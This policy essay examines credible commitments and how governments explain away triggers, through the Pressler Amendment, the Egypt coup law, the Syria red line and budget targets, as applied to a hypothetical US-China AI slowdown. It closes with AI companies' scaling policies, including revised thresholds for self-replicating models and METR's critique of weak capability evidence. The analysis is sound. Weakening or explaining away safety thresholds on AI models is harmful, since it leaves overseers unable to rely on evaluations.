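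A government will hesitate to make an insincere promise only if making it could hurt the government. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a promise risky in this sense. They can sink costs by paying upfront for something like mobilizing troops, whether or not they later follow through. Or they can tie their hands, so that they suffer only if they don't follow through, usually because domestic audiences would punish them (audience costs). In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely.

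Thomas Schelling illustrated binding commitment with a game of chicken, in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window. This forces the other driver to swerve, but only if he sees the wheel go. If he has just thrown out his own wheel too, they crash.

### Do voters punish a broken promise?

Researchers have mostly studied audience costs with surveys, because leaders who expect heavy punishment for empty threats avoid making them, so that punishment is rarely observed. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans about a president facing one country's invasion of its neighbor. In some versions the president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to intervene and then didn't. Approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat. The penalty appeared under many conditions and grew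 as the president escalated further before backing down. However, Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz didn't compare this penalty with the political cost of going to war. A threat isn't credible if carrying it out would hurt the president more than backing down.

An American promise to slow down is a promise to refrain from something, so it is closer to a promise to stay out of a conflict than to a threat to use force. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested reactions to breaking both kinds of commitment on 2,226 people recruited online. Some read about a president who threatened to use force, and others about one who promised to stay out. Some of those who read about a reversal also learned that the president had cited new information and that military experts agreed with the change.

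| What the president announced | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not asked |
| Would use force | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would use force | Used force | 53% | not asked |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues found that a president who dropped a threat lost 22 points of approval, and one who broke a promise to stay out lost 12. When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking the promise fell to about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The penalty for dropping the threat disappeared, with 39 percent of respondents approving, against 33 percent for a president who never made a threat, though that difference was not statistically significant. Levendusky and Horowitz had tested the same excuse in 2012.

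Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and again found a penalty for dropping a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports that Democrats and Republicans punished Donald Trump equally for abandoning a threat, and that both punished him less if he said he had acted in America's interest. A president who abandoned a slowdown could make the same claim and cite intelligence that most voters would never see.

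The wording of the promise may matter, though. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have punished leaders more for dropping a threat than for breaking a promise to "stay out" because the threat specified what would trigger the response. A promise to "stay out" has no conditions, so listeners may take it to mean "for now". If that is right, the public would punish a leader more for breaking a slowdown promise with a clear threshold than for breaking a general pledge of caution. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

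Surveys may also exaggerate the whole effect. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* argues that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so a survey that describes one is likely to show a penalty even if they don't care about the country's reputation.

Historians and political scientists have looked for audience costs in real crises and found few. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any evidence that fear of such costs made a difference. Leaders almost always kept some room to maneuver, as when the Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Voters cared more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard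 found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He stressed that audience-cost theory requires the adversary to understand that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down, and he found little sign that adversaries reasoned this way. In *Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), Slantchev replied that both sides had already ruled out force in several of these cases, so nobody should expect audience costs to appear in them.

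Slantchev's objection is fair, but it doesn't help much with AI. If voters judge the policy itself, they will punish a president for racing past the threshold when they fear AI and forgive it when they fear China, whether or not the president made a promise. Chinese analysts would then learn more from American opinion on AI than from the president's speech.

### Chinese promises

The Communist Party doesn't face elections, but it still cares about public opinion. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of a government that made empty threats or broke commitments, because people worried about China's international reputation. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two more survey experiments for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit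 threat to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk even when nothing came of it, and they were more forgiving if the government said that restraint now would bring success later. Beijing can therefore talk tough without committing itself, and Washington has to work out whether a particular statement was specific enough that backing down would bring public disapproval.

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) describes another way Chinese leaders can signal their intentions, which is by allowing or stopping nationalist protests. Protests are risky for an authoritarian government and hard to suppress once they grow, so allowing them shows resolve and stopping them early shows a wish to compromise. Beijing allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after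 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. This signal would be hard to adapt to an AI slowdown, because few people are likely to protest over one.

A public statement may achieve little by itself, as China's best-known promise of restraint shows. On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. It has repeated the pledge ever since, but many American analysts discount it. Admiral Charles Richard, then in charge of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2020 that he could drive a truck through it.

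For decades, China's nuclear forces made its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first more believable. China kept a small arsenal and is thought to have stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which made the force poorly suited to striking first. Since about 2020, China has built hundreds of new missile silos and enlarged its arsenal, so Americans have less reason to trust the pledge, although its wording hasn't changed.

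China has also never been in a war where using nuclear weapons first would clearly have helped it. Its sixty years of keeping the no-first-use pledge are therefore weak evidence of what it would do in such a war. Chinese officials could make the same argument about an American promise to slow AI development, which requires no sacrifice until AI reaches the threshold.

### Telling only the rival

Instead of making a promise publicly, a government can make it through private diplomacy. It can also write a plan that it shows to nobody abroad. Both alternatives are secret, but they have quite different effects. The table compares all three options for the running example.

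| Form of the commitment | Who knows about it | Effect on Chinese beliefs | Who could object to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Everyone | Can reassure or deter | Voters, companies, allies and Beijing |
| Private message to Beijing | A few officials in each country | Can reassure or deter, usually less strongly | Beijing, which could also make it public |
| Internal plan | A few American officials | None unless it leaks | Those officials |

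In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki argues that a private threat can work as well as a public one. Earlier models assumed that only the leader making a threat had to answer to an audience. In his model, the leader receiving it does too, so giving in to a public threat is humiliating. A private threat is less credible but easier to yield to. He illustrates this with a dispute over the Alaskan border, in which Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would use force if arbitration failed. The British member of the tribunal sided with the Americans in 1903, and Britain didn't have to give in to a public ultimatum. Chinese leaders might likewise find it easier to slow AI development if they didn't appear to be obeying Washington.

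Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) that secret reassurance can be believable because secrets can come out. A leader who secretly offers an enemy a concession gives that enemy something damaging to reveal.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept quiet about it. When the ambassador brought him a letter setting out the deal, Kennedy handed it back. According to the ambassador's report, Kennedy said that such a document could irreparably harm his political career if it surfaced. The United States had removed the missiles by the following April.

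That promise had to last only six months, under one president. In February 1990, in a private conversation about German reunification, US Secretary of State James Baker assured the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that NATO wouldn't move eastward. No treaty included such a promise. NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999, and Russia and the West still argue about what Baker's words committed anyone to. If the AI threshold is several years away, a private assurance about it would probably have to outlast the president who gave it, and the Baker case suggests it might not.

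Patell and Guest class private assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that a government can make without giving anything up and that therefore prove little. They still see some value in regular contact, because a rival can learn from fresh assurances whether American aims are changing. Cheap talk also had some effect in laboratory games run by Tingley and Walter (2011), where such threats deterred opponents early on and made the people who issued them more willing to fight. But a player in a laboratory loses much less by believing a false statement than China would.

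A private message also doesn't help with the investment problem. Companies can't build fewer data centers in response to a promise they haven't heard. A president who wanted them to prepare for a slowdown would have to tell them, and by then Beijing would know as well.

An internal plan can still be useful, because it prepares agencies to act and officials who want to ignore it have to explain themselves to colleagues. An extreme example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch a retaliatory strike. Its designers hoped that leaders who could count on this would feel less pressure to launch on a warning that might be false. But Moscow never told Washington about it, so it couldn't deter an American attack. Similarly, if the United States had an unpublished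 plan for an AI slowdown, Beijing would still prepare for an opponent that intended to race.

### What a public line gives away

When a country states a line publicly, its rival also learns what it can do without crossing that line. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. For years critics blamed the speech for the invasion, although historians who have used the Soviet archives doubt that it had much influence on the decision. Still, the risk is real, because if Washington announced that it would act once AI did most AI research, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would do nothing when AI did 45 percent of it.

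A rival can also advance in small steps and learn from the response to each. Schelling compared this to a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a fight. Under a joint limit on automated AI research, a Chinese developer might first report late, then leave one research team out of its reports, then count a lightly supervised system's output as human work. If Washington ignored the late report, it would have a harder time objecting to the missing team. After a few such steps, Beijing would know roughly how much Washington would tolerate, and the official limit would matter less.

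A government can discourage a rival from probing its limits by promising a small response to small violations. It can also leave the line vague, which Snyder and Borghard found leaders usually do. Vagueness makes probing riskier because the rival can't be sure how close it is to the line. But it also leaves the leader free to do nothing, as critics said of President Obama's "red line" on chemical weapons in Syria. And companies can't plan around a slowdown that might begin at any of several points.

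Publishing the indicator also shows the rival what to hide, so foreign intelligence services may lose access to a figure that companies once discussed freely. A one-sided promise reveals when the United States plans to slow down. A rival eight months behind could save up chips for that period and try to overtake the United States. A president who knew this would be more tempted to break the promise, so Beijing would have more reason to doubt it.

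### When both sides have triggers

Each country may want its own trigger for giving up restraint if the other cheats. Economists have studied a similar arrangement in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, members can't see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats but also when demand is weak. So they set a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, everyone produces freely for a fixed period before the cartel resumes.

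Under the right settings, no cartel member ever cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The members can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to go through with the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they skipped one.

Suppose the United States and China have both slowed down, and each checks every three months whether the other is complying. Each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Together they make 16 checks over two years, so the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. The agreement is more likely than not to break down at least once, even though both governments keep to it. If the false alarm rate is 1 percent, the chance of a breakdown falls to 15 percent.

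A false alarm in one country can also set off the other's trigger. If an error leads Washington to resume large training runs, the Chinese trigger fires correctly, because the Americans really have resumed. Each government can truthfully say that it only followed its rule. Something like this happened in 1914, when Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30 and Germany, whose war plan depended on moving before Russia was ready, declared war on August 1. Historians still disagree about how much the war plans, rather than the leaders, caused the war.

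Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a false breakdown over two years from 56 percent to about 3 percent, if errors in successive checks are unrelated. They may be related, since a mistaken estimate of Chinese computing power could easily last more than three months. Waiting for a second alarm also gives a real cheater another three months.

Better monitoring helps more, because it allows a milder response. Suppose cheating for one quarter is worth 4 units to a government and raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 50 percent. To deter cheating, the response must inflict a loss of more than 4 ÷ 0.45, or about 8.9 units. Honest governments then lose about 0.44 units a quarter, on average, to false alarms. If inspectors could cut false alarms to 1 percent and catch 90 percent of cheating, a loss of 4.5 units would be enough, and honest governments would lose about a tenth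 as much.

Cartel members in Green and Porter's model can go back to cooperating after a price war, but two countries might not be able to if one gained a decisive lead while cooperation had broken down. This is a strong reason for the first response to be reversible, such as an urgent inspection or a temporary halt to talks.

### Which American promises China could believe

Patell and Guest start with the hardest promise to believe, that the United States wouldn't threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. Such a promise matters because a rival that fears for its survival might attack first or try to sabotage American AI projects.

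In the basic model, a government that would abuse its power has a strong incentive to make the same promise as one that wouldn't, since both want to avoid being attacked. The rival therefore can't tell from the promise which kind of government it faces. A promise that ties the government's hands can still work if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, because then even a government that would otherwise abuse its power keeps it.

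Audience costs are unlikely to be large enough to make American assurances credible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt these costs would be enough on their own.

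One proposal is to combine several weaker measures. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and tighten its oversight of covert action. The Defense Department could stop hiding AI-derived weapons programs from most of the congressional committees that oversee it. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Some of these steps might backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons could convince Beijing that such weapons were coming.

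A stronger option is to keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek calls this kind of recoverable deposit a reducible cost. In his experiments, it was the only kind of signal that improved credibility even when the cost was low, but his participants weren't deciding whether to trust a country on its way to dominance. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

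They also consider a mechanism that would automatically disable important American systems after a US first strike. Like the cartel's trigger price, it could be set off by a false alarm, and without an override the result could be disastrous. But a government powerful enough to need such a restraint might also be able to misuse an override.

The more hopeful result is that China may not have to be certain of American restraint. Suppose a preventive war would do China 20 units of harm and American domination would do it 100 (the numbers are invented). China is better off waiting as long as it puts the chance of domination below 20 percent. Say it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring such power, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that Washington would then abuse it. The product is 24 percent, so China attacks. If the measures lower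 the chance of abuse to 50 percent, the product falls to 15 percent and China waits. But if China were already sure that AI could bring such power and that the United States would get it first, the same measures would leave the chance of domination at 50 percent, and China would still attack.

American promises are therefore easiest to believe early, while China still doubts that anyone will gain such power. A promise to slow down once AI does most AI research may not take effect until late, when breaking it could bring the greatest advantage. Beijing would have more reason to believe a promise to admit inspectors next year, or to forgo training runs of a certain size for as long as China does the same. Washington would lose little by keeping such a promise, and Beijing would soon know whether Washington had kept it.

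## How governments avoid acting when a trigger fires

A government that no longer wants to keep a promise may not have to break it openly. It can claim that the threshold hasn't been reached, or that the promise doesn't apply to this case. Avoiding a promised response like this is called explaining away, and officials have six main ways to do it. They can ask for more certainty, redefine a key term, or decline to make a finding. If the law allows, they can admit that the threshold has been crossed and waive the response. They can also get the rule amended, or do what it literally requires in a way that defeats its purpose.

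A government can easily redefine a trigger's terms to avoid acting. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president about 60 days to end American involvement in "hostilities" that Congress hasn't authorized. When that time ran out during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration said the operation didn't amount to hostilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the operation involved about a dozen ships and 100 aircraft, and everyone taking part received extra pay for being in imminent danger.

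### Pakistan's bomb and the Pressler Amendment

In the 1980s the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. Pakistan was secretly developing a nuclear bomb, and some senators wanted to cut off all aid to it. Senator Larry Pressler offered a compromise. In *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, he argued that a drastic cut would have hurt both countries while 120,000 Soviet troops were on Pakistan's border. His 1985 amendment allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes the first test as factual and the second as a matter of judgment.

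Perkovich (2006) reports in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that the Reagan administration encouraged the amendment to head off harsher sanctions. The government that the rule was supposed to bind therefore helped choose a threshold it could accept.

Presidents certified Pakistan every year from 1985 to 1989, while evidence that it was building a bomb grew stronger. In 1984 Reagan had told Pakistan's leader, General Zia ul-Haq, that enriching uranium above 5 percent would be unacceptable. About a week after the October 1986 certification, the *Washington Post* article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* cited intelligence that Pakistan had reached 93.5 percent, which is enough for a bomb. One source said the country was "two screwdriver turns" away from a complete weapon. An official who monitored the program said the administration wouldn't punish Pakistan even if it found a bomb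 in Zia's basement.

The word "possess" left room for argument. Pakistan claimed that it had no bomb because it had not assembled one. Pressler (1995), in *Pakistan and the F-16's*, told the Senate that by this logic a country could own hundreds of nuclear weapons as long as it left the last screw loose on each. For the second test, the presidents' letters to Congress argued every year that aid was the best available means of dissuading Pakistan. By that reasoning, bad news about the bomb program was another reason to continue the aid.

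A 1987 criminal case shows how officials can move from one way of avoiding action to the next. In July, US authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani trying to buy a special steel used in uranium centrifuges. Another 1985 law, the Solarz amendment, required the United States to cut off aid to any country whose government or agents illegally tried to obtain American material for a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reproduces what officials wrote to each other about the case.

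State Department lawyers wanted more evidence and asked whether the president could wait for Pervez's trial to finish. Representative Stephen Solarz replied that Congress had meant him to act as soon as the evidence made a violation more likely than not. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, feared that his colleagues would "lawyer their way around" the law. A jury convicted Pervez on December 17, and Reagan certified the same day that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In January he accepted that the Solarz amendment applied, then waived it. Representative Jim Leach had warned months earlier that the law put the administration under so much pressure that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". The White House (1988) argued that cutting off aid would damage American strategic interests and probably wouldn't stop the bomb program.

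The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan once more that October, although some officials later acknowledged that Pakistan had probably crossed several earlier American red lines by then. He stopped certifying in October 1990, and the aid ended. The United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters, including 17 for which Pakistan had paid about $650 million. Perkovich dates Pakistan's first basic nuclear capability to 1987, so the trigger fired about three years late.

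Bush probably enforced the law when he did mainly because he no longer needed Pakistan, but the evidence had also changed. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1991 that Pakistan had machined six nuclear warheads in July 1990, which would have made another certification much harder to defend.

Reagan's choice to put the Afghan war first was reasonable, and Congress repeatedly went along with it. The certifications were a problem because they presented a choice between two goals as a finding of fact. Perkovich argues that Pakistanis saw Washington apply the rules only when it suited American interests and lost what respect they had for those rules, while the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan built a network that sold nuclear technology abroad.

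The late cutoff may still have had some effect. Pressler credits it with getting Pakistan to stop making highly enriched uranium. A British diplomatic record, Nonpro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), describes Pakistani officials telling an American envoy that they had stopped, but that domestic politics prevented them from destroying the bomb cores they already had. If the cutoff had come earlier, Pakistan might have had fewer cores by then, or the United States might have lost its supply route to the rebels.

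### Egypt and the coup that nobody declared

On July 3, 2013, the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first democratically elected president. American law required most aid to stop if a military coup, or a coup in which the army played a decisive role, deposed an elected leader. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.55 billion a year, $1.3 billion of it for the military. Senators John McCain and Patrick Leahy both called the takeover a coup, according to CBS News' *Egypt*.

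The administration spent about three weeks studying whether there had been a coup and then announced that it would not decide. "The law does not require us to make a formal determination", an official said in ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013), adding that making one was not in the national interest. The official was right about the wording of the law. Congress had specified what should happen after a coup but hadn't required anyone to decide by a certain date whether one had occurred. In a briefing transcript published by Lawfare, a reporter granted that the government was obeying the letter of the law and asked about its spirit, which the State Department's spokeswoman called very theoretical.

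The government's next actions came closer to complying with the coup law than its statements did. In August, Connecticut Public (2013) reported that the government had quietly suspended most military aid, while officials insisted that they hadn't decided what to do about the remaining $585 million. In October, the government openly withheld most military aid pending progress on democracy in Egypt. Officials told congressional aides that they had decided to respect the law, Arab News reported, but they still wouldn't use the word "coup".

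Elliott Abrams, a former US official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the law was too rigid because it would block aid even to a government that took power in a coup but was fighting Al Qaeda. He thought the honest course was to ask Congress for a waiver at once. The administration asked after almost four months, and Congress made an exception for Egypt in January 2014. Majorities in both parties had wanted the aid to continue all along, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the administration could probably have had its exception much sooner. Instead, it showed later administrations that they could escape the law by saying nothing. Newsday called this precedent a wide opening to get around such laws.

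### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that if Syria moved or used "a whole bunch of chemical weapons", it would cross a red line and change his calculus. He didn't say how many weapons he meant or what he would do. Reports of small attacks followed in December and March. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin, but said it needed firmer proof. This demand for more certainty was fair, since the United States had invaded Iraq ten years earlier over weapons that didn't exist. In June the administration concluded that Syria had crossed the line and promised the rebels more support.

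On August 21 a sarin attack near Damascus killed an estimated 1,300 civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons*. Obama prepared to bomb Syria, then announced on August 31 that he would first ask Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Before Congress voted, Russia offered to help remove the weapons. The United States and Russia reached an agreement on September 14, and by the following June international teams had removed more than 1,300 metric tons of chemicals from Syria, as the History News Network recounts.

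Supporters think the removal of Syria's chemical weapons vindicated the red line. The Arms Control Association's *Huge Advance in Chemical Weapons Arms Control* treats it as a great success, achieved during a war, and the History News Network doubts that bombing could have achieved as much. The airstrikes could not have destroyed the stockpile safely, but without the threat of them Syria would have had little reason to give it up.

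But the red line was about using chemical weapons, and Syria kept using them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Syria Red Line, Three Years Later* (2016) notes that the White House itself condemned new attacks that August. After another sarin attack in April 2017, The Hill's *With Syria chemical attack, another Obama foreign policy deal fails hard* pointed out that officials had first spoken of removing all the weapons, and later only "declared" ones or "nearly all" of them.

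The deal also can't justify Obama's decision to go to Congress, because he gave up a quick strike before Russia had offered anything. In a study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Yacoubian considers the alternative of limited strikes followed immediately by intensive diplomacy. She also suggests that a more careful statement in 2012, backed by a strategy, might have led to fewer atrocities.

### The deficit targets of 1985

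The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a specific maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded that maximum, automatic cuts would make up the difference, half from defense and half from other programs, with Social Security and some others exempt. Phil Gramm, one of its sponsors, later said the threat of cuts was meant to "force compromise and action", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

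In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism because it relied on an official who answered to Congress. Congress fixed this in 1987 by giving the job of declaring a breach to the president's budget office. It also raised the deficit targets and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
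|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 |

Deficits could exceed the targets by this much partly because the test used a forecast. Officials estimated the deficit in August and updated the estimate in October only for new laws, so nothing happened if the economy then turned out worse. The government could also satisfy the rule without changing its finances, because one-time asset sales and payments shifted into a different year counted as savings. In 1989 Congress moved a military payday from October 1 to late September, which put the cost into a fiscal year that had already been tested.

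By October 1990, the budget office was forecasting a deficit of $147 billion, against a target of $64 billion under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. Closing that gap would have meant cutting the defense programs covered by the law by 35 percent and the other covered programs by 32 percent. President Bush and Congress agreed instead on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. They replaced the fixed targets with caps on annual spending and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

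The 1987 change mostly gave Congress more time. The 1990 change is easier to defend, because Congress controls spending but not recessions, and because the new rules came with actual savings. The change could even count as a success for the threat of cuts, which Gramm saw as the law's purpose. But in December 2002 Congress avoided the new rules too, by resetting the accumulated balance to zero to prevent automatic cuts.

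### Telling bad faith from a sound override

Outsiders can't see officials' motives, but one clue is whether officials openly admit that they are setting a rule aside. When Reagan waived the Solarz amendment, he admitted that Pakistan had broken the law and gave his reasons for the waiver, which Congress could have disputed. The yearly certifications gave Congress much less to dispute, because in them officials denied that there was anything to excuse.

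It also matters whether the reason for not acting arose after the trigger was set. The Soviet army was already in Afghanistan when Congress passed the Pressler and Solarz amendments, so lawmakers knew about the war when they set those triggers. By contrast, nobody drawing a red line in 2012 could have known that Russia would offer to help disarm Syria.

An honest override also tends to replace the promised response with something that serves the same purpose. The 1990 budget deal did this, and the removal of Syria's weapons did so in part. In exchange for the 1988 waiver, the United States got little more than Pakistan's pledge to tighten its purchasing procedures. The waiver shows that officials can be open about a decision and still be wrong, since it was candid but weak on the other two counts.

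### What makes avoidance likely

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often governments avoid acting on triggers. Suppose governments avoid acting on one trigger in five, and people remember 90 percent of those cases but only 10 percent of the cases in which governments act. About 70 percent of the remembered cases would then be cases of avoidance.

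The United States has applied the coup law more often than the Egypt case suggests. It cut aid after coups in Thailand and Fiji in 2006, Madagascar in 2009 and Mali in 2012, and few people outside those countries noticed. The nuclear sanctions of 1998 also took effect within days. Comparing cases under the same rule, or in the same country, is more informative than counting failures, and it suggests four conditions that affect whether a government acts.

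Vague terms make it easier for governments to avoid acting. Pakistan could dispute whether it possessed a bomb in 1987, but not the tests it announced in 1998. The comparison is imperfect because the Afghan war was also over by 1998. Governments can avoid precise triggers too. Nobody could argue about what $64 billion meant, so Congress changed the number. Precise thresholds seem to push governments away from less visible methods, such as redefinition, and toward amendments and waivers, which more people have to approve and everyone can see.

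**When the people who declare that a trigger has fired would suffer the consequences**, they have a reason not to look. Under the Pressler Amendment and the coup law, the administration responsible for the finding would have lost an ally's cooperation by making it. The 1987 budget law likewise let the president's own staff decide whether the president faced automatic cuts.

A large, all-or-nothing response makes officials less willing to admit that a trigger has been met. In 1986 automatic cuts of 4 to 5 percent took effect under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law, and Congress voted to keep them even after the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism. When the law called for cuts of about a third in 1990, Congress abandoned it. Leach saw the same problem with aid to Pakistan and suggested cutting off only part of it.

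Officials can present inaction as a duty when acting would help a rival. In 1987, the State Department warned in talking points that punishing Pakistan would weaken the president's position in talks with Moscow. Within days of the coup in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised the country $12 billion, nearly eight times the yearly American aid. Officials could reasonably say that if they cut off aid, Washington would lose its influence without hurting the generals much.

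### If AI crossed the line

The American promise to slow down once AI does most AI research meets all four conditions. "Most" is vague, the president would both declare that the threshold had been crossed and bear the consequences, a slowdown is a large step, and China could gain from it. The table gives imagined examples of what officials might say on each route, and what would make it a fair point.

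| Route | What officials could say | When they would have a point |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more certainty | "Estimates of the speedup run from 1.3 to 3 times. We need another quarter of data." | They say beforehand what result would settle it |
| Redefine the term | "AI writes the code, but people choose the experiments, so people still do the research." | Human choices really do limit the pace |
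| Decline to make a finding | "Nothing requires us to calculate AI's share of research." | Publishing a finding would reveal secrets, and Congress gets it privately |
| Waive the response | "AI has crossed the line, but slowing down now would hand China the lead." | The lead is much smaller than it was when they made the promise |
| Amend the rule | "Half was the wrong threshold. The new one is 90 percent." | The old measure has stopped tracking the danger |
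| Comply in form only | "We promised to negotiate, and we have invited Beijing to talks." | The talks have a deadline, and the riskiest training stops meanwhile |

Several of these statements could be true at once, so an official who sincerely believed that a slowdown was dangerous could avoid acting without lying, by choosing a true statement that led to no action.

The first route would probably be the most tempting, because it commits officials to nothing and sounds responsible. The delay would also do more harm with AI than it did with Pakistan, where it lasted years but the weapons program moved slowly. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it would almost triple in the six months taken up by two requests for another quarter of data.

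## What AI companies did when they reached their own thresholds

AI companies have already had to decide whether they had crossed their own thresholds and how to respond. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Most follow the if-then pattern, requiring stronger safeguards if a model develops a dangerous capability.

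A company can respond alone, and it can rewrite its rule more easily than Congress can amend a law. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, and the company had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Anthropic also measures its own models and declares the result. But a president worried about national security would probably be more tempted to break a promise than a company worried about losing customers.

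### Acting before the evidence was clear

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

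In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its preset tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The same revision loosened other rules. Anthropic would run full assessments every six months instead of every three, and it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer. It also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint that called for more testing.

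The new burden of proof affected Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon. Although it hadn't established that the model could do this, it activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. Under Anthropic's rule, this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards, whereas American officials in the 1980s had treated uncertainty about Pakistan's bomb as a reason to wait.

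Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The safeguards took a lot of work, but both companies still released their products.

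### What Anthropic stopped promising

The next threshold was harder to meet. Under the 2025 rules, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, it reported that most of its automated tests for this ability had become too easy for the model. It still concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold, based partly on a survey of its own staff.

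METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from such automation was very low. It found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the release. It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

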